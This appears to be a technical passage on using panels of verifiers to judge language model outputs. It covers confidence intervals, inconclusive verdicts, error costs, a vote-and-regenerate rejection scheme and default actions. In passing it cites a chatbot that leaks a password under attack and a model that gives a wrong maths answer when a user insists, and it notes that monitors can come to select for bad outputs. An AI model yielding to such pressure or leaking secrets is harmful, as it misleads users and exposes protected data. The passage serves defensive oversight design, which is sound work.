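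That panel of four looks cheap only because the model leaves out the cost of wrong verdicts. In the evenly spread batch, four verifiers cost just 7c more than 21, but they give the wrong verdict on 1.25% of outputs, compared with 0.34% for 21. If each wrong verdict costs as much as 1,000 votes, the gap grows from 7c to about 16c. A team should therefore set a minimum panel size before using the formula, or add the expected cost of wrong verdicts to the total.

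### Resolving more outputs by accepting more errors

A team can also shrink the inconclusive zone without adding verifiers by loosening the rule. The table compares four rules on an evenly spread batch of 1,000 outputs, with 100 verifiers per output and a threshold of 0.5.

| Rule | Inconclusive | Wrong fails | Wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for both verdicts | 188 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% interval for both verdicts | 129 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
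| Fail on the observed rate, pass on the 95% interval | 99 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Majority vote | 10 (ties) | 17 | 17 |

Lowering the confidence level to 80% makes the inconclusive zone about a third narrower but increases both kinds of error. An exact interval at 80% allows a 10% chance of a wrong verdict on an output right next to the threshold, instead of 2.5%. The trade looks good for this batch, with 59 more verdicts and only three or four more mistakes. In the mostly disputed batch, the same change raises the number of verdicts from 440 to about 600, and wrong verdicts from four to about 16.

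The third row shows the asymmetric rule from *Rigel-Ladon*. For a panel, this rule roughly halves the inconclusive zone, and the only errors it increases are wrong fails. With 100 verifiers, an output just under the threshold would fail about 46% of the time.

The asymmetry made no difference to the results of the tests that used this rule in *Rigel-Ladon*. Whenever a model failed one of these tests, its whole interval was on the failing side of the threshold, so it would also have failed under the three-way rule. For example, one model had to keep 90% of its two-option accuracy when the number of options rose to twelve. It kept 77%, with an interval from 72% to 82%.

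### Discarding doubtful outputs

If a system can easily produce another output, it doesn't need to decide whether a doubtful one is acceptable. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have n calls to a language model vote on each response. If at least k of them approve, the system releases the response. Otherwise it generates a new one and repeats the vote. (Here k counts approvals, not fails.)

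Let b be the share of generated responses that are bad, and let P_bad and P_good be the chances that a bad or a good response gets at least k approvals. The share of released responses that are bad is then

b·P_bad / ( b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good )

The denominator is the chance that a response gets through, so the average number of attempts per release is one divided by that chance. Multiplying this average by the cost of one response and its n checks gives the cost per release.

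Watts and Sokol tried this on a maths problem where GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time after a user insisted on it. With six checks per response, 15.6% of 1,000 released answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In another test, a customer service bot revealed a password in 22% of its responses to an attack, but in only 3.2% of the released responses. The paper's stated rule is four approvals out of six, but its formulas give its main predictions for the two tests (15.5% and 2.2%) only if three approvals are enough.

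A low k lets more bad outputs through, and repeated attempts make this worse. By the formulas, a wrong maths answer gets three approvals only 11% of the time, but wrong answers make up 15.5% of releases because so many of the attempts are wrong. A high k discards more good outputs. For example, a 95% Wilson interval with a threshold of 0.5 requires all six checks to approve. Fewer than 0.1% of released answers would then be wrong, but the system would discard 85% of its right answers, and each release would cost 48 times as much as an unchecked answer.

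Those figures are optimistic because they assume that all bad responses are equally likely to be approved. The paper's more careful estimate, which allows approval rates to vary between responses, is that each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds about 10 times the cost of an unchecked answer in the maths test and 13 times in the password test. The failure rate can keep falling indefinitely only if some good response has a higher approval rate than every bad one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible responses is enormous. If one bad response is approved more often than any good one, a stricter rule eventually selects for it.

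Regeneration also hides failures. If a question is beyond the generator, every attempt is bad, and the system keeps trying until the verifiers approve one. In the maths test, that would take about nine attempts on average if acceptance required three approvals out of six. Limiting the number of attempts and then sending the question to a person prevents this. Regeneration also works only when the output can be replaced, so it doesn't help a team that has to assess a particular clinical note or published answer.

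### Reporting the doubt or forcing a verdict

The main argument for reporting an inconclusive result is that anyone who later uses a forced verdict, for example to train a model, can't tell it from a well-supported one. Inconclusive results also show where more work would help, if they are reported with their intervals. Five fail votes out of ten and 500 out of 1,000 are both inconclusive at a threshold of 0.5, but the first interval runs from 0.24 to 0.76 and the second from 0.47 to 0.53. The first output needs more verifiers, while the second divides the verifier population about evenly, so more votes probably wouldn't settle it.

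The argument for forcing a verdict is that an output either goes to the user or it doesn't, so applying a fixed default to inconclusive outputs is itself a verdict, and often a poor one. Suppose 70% of verifiers would fail an output, the threshold is 0.5 and ten verifiers vote. The three-way rule fails the output only 15% of the time. If the team releases everything inconclusive, it releases this output 85% of the time, whereas a majority vote would pass it only 5% of the time and tie in another 10%. The limit on wrong verdicts doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover what happens to inconclusive outputs.

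Forcing a verdict is also less harmful when panels are large, because the inconclusive outputs then have failure probabilities close to the threshold. Releasing an output that 51% of verifiers would fail is seldom much worse than releasing one that 49% would fail. This argument doesn't hold with ten verifiers, since an inconclusive output could easily have a p of 0.3 or 0.7.

The team can avoid most of the conflict by recording the result as inconclusive, with its interval, and then separately choosing an action based on the votes and the consequences of each option.

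### Choosing a default

The losses used to set the two thresholds for a weak score can also determine the default action for an inconclusive output. Let π be the probability, given the votes, that the output should fail. The expected loss is π·A for releasing it, (1 − π)·R for blocking it, and 1 for escalating it, assuming the strong verifier settles whether it should fail.

The interval alone doesn't determine π, which also depends on how failure probabilities are spread across the batch. If they are spread evenly and the threshold is 0.5, an output with seven fails out of ten has a π of 89%. The table shows the best action for that output under four sets of costs, measured in strong checks.

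| Cost of releasing a bad output (A) | Cost of blocking a good one (R) | Expected cost: release | Expected cost: block | Expected cost: escalate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 17.7 | 0.06 | 1 | Block |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1 | Release |
| 20 | 20 | 17.7 | 2.3 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1 | Block, as most votes suggest |

Blocking is the right default when a bad output could do serious harm and a good one is easy to replace. An example is a chatbot's answer about a drug dose, since the user could ask a pharmacist instead. With the values in the first row, the team should release an inconclusive output only if π is below about 2%.

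Releasing inconclusive outputs suits the opposite case, such as a filter for off-topic comments, where letting one through does little harm but deleting a legitimate comment drives people away. At the costs in the second row, the team should block an inconclusive comment only if π is above about 98%, and seven fails out of ten give only 89%. A strong check is never worthwhile there, because it costs twice as much as releasing a bad comment.

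Escalation is worthwhile when both mistakes are serious, as with a draft radiology report that could miss a tumour if released or delay treatment if blocked. With the values in the third row, the team should escalate whenever π is between 5% and 95%, which covers most inconclusive results from a small panel. It should check in advance that its specialists can handle the load. With ten verifiers per output, an evenly spread batch of 1,000 would leave about 640 outputs inconclusive, and a queue that long would delay outputs so much that escalating them would effectively block them.

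When wrongly accepting or rejecting an output would do too little harm to justify a strong check, as with suggested titles for a document, the team can follow the verifiers' majority vote and tolerate some wrong classifications.
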